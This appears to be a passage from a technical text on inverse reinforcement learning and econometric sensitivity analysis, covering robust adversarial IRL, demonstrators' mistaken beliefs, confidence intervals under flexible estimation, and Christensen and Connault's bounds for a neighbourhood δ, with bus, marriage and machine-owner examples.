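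Their remedy is a two-player game in which the learner chooses each action with probability α, and otherwise an opponent chooses it to minimise the total reward. This has the same effect as changing the transition probabilities, so training against the opponent prepares the learner for a range of environments. The algorithm looks for a reward under which the two players together reproduce the demonstrations, then uses only the learner's policy. In the driving example, the opponent can account for some of the collisions, so the learner does not have to seek them out. Viano and colleagues found that this learner performed more steadily than the standard one when the environments differed, in both finite and continuous problems. A low α protects against larger differences but can make the learner needlessly cautious.

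This mismatch can arise without a false belief. The driver on the icy road knows that it is icy, so b equals the true probabilities where the demonstrations took place. An analyst with enough recordings could estimate those probabilities and use them in equation (6). If the driver wrongly thought the road was dry, the analyst could still learn from the recordings that it was icy, but not what the driver believed. The guarantee does not cover that case, because it assumes that the demonstrator behaves optimally in their own environment.

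### What a confidence interval covers

Even a well-specified model gives uncertain estimates when data are limited. Van der Laan and colleagues show how to calculate this uncertainty when the choice and transition probabilities are estimated with flexible machine learning methods. Such methods usually introduce biases that make ordinary confidence intervals too narrow or centred in the wrong place. Their estimator corrects for the leading part of this bias, so the intervals have the right coverage in large samples.

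They also reduce the need for an anchor. To compare two policies in the same environment, the analyst can use log π(a|s) as the reward. It differs from the true reward by shaping, which changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so the difference between the two policies' values is correct. The analyst can also estimate the value of letting the agent choose again from a smaller set of actions.

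All of this assumes softmax choice, a known discount factor and an agent who plans with the true transition probabilities. The interval describes how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample if those assumptions held.

In the earlier example, the owner believes the risk is 10 per cent when it is 40 per cent. An analyst knows the true risk and assumes that the owner does too. With 1,000 observed decisions about running machines and 1,000 about broken ones, the analyst's 95 per cent confidence interval for the reward runs from about 0.52 to 0.72. With 100,000 decisions of each kind, it runs from 0.61 to 0.63. The true reward is 0.16, so the extra data narrow the interval around a wrong value.

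Christensen and Connault calculate confidence sets for the ends of their bounds, which allow for sampling error as well as the chosen departure from the model. For the buses with δ = 0.01, these sets matched the estimated bounds up to rounding, although the calculation treated the mileage probabilities as known. A tiny change in the assumed shocks therefore mattered far more in that application than the limited number of observed choices.

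### When the range is too wide

Bounds help with a decision if every value in the range supports the same choice. If Germany's extra subsidy cost $200 million in total, the worst-case benefit of $309 million would exceed it. If it cost $400 million, the bounds alone would not show whether consumers gain more than taxpayers pay.

Christensen and Connault's study of marriage shows that a conclusion can fail when an assumption is relaxed only slightly. Chiappori, Salanié and Weiss had found that the gain from marriage for white American women with a degree, compared with those with only some college education, rose from negative to positive between the cohorts born in 1941 and 1968. When Christensen and Connault allowed the distribution of preferences to vary within a neighbourhood of size δ = 0.01, the range included zero for every cohort. Their *Supplement to "Counterfactual Sensitivity and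 Robustness"* (2023) reports that two other measures of distance gave nearly identical bounds at this size.

They then required the distribution to treat different types of potential spouse more symmetrically. This narrowed the range by about two thirds for small values of δ and restored some evidence of a rise. But the improvement came from another assumption about preferences, which an analyst would have to defend.

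The choice of δ also needs to be justified, and it can be easier to discuss if we ask how large δ must be to reverse the decision. Suppose a manufacturer would withhold news about breakdowns only if it expected fewer than 85 per cent of owners to continue after hearing it. In the machine example, this requires owners to believe that the risk is below 25 per cent, which corresponds to a δ of about 0.05. People who know the owners can judge whether their beliefs could plausibly be that far from the true risk of 40 per cent, and a survey could check what owners believe.

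Even a very large δ does not cover every error. If someone thinks an outcome is possible but its estimated probability is zero, the KL distance is infinite, so every finite δ excludes that belief. The bounds for the machine owner also assume that the owner plans well, so they would not cover one who knows the risk but leaves running machines alone out of habit.
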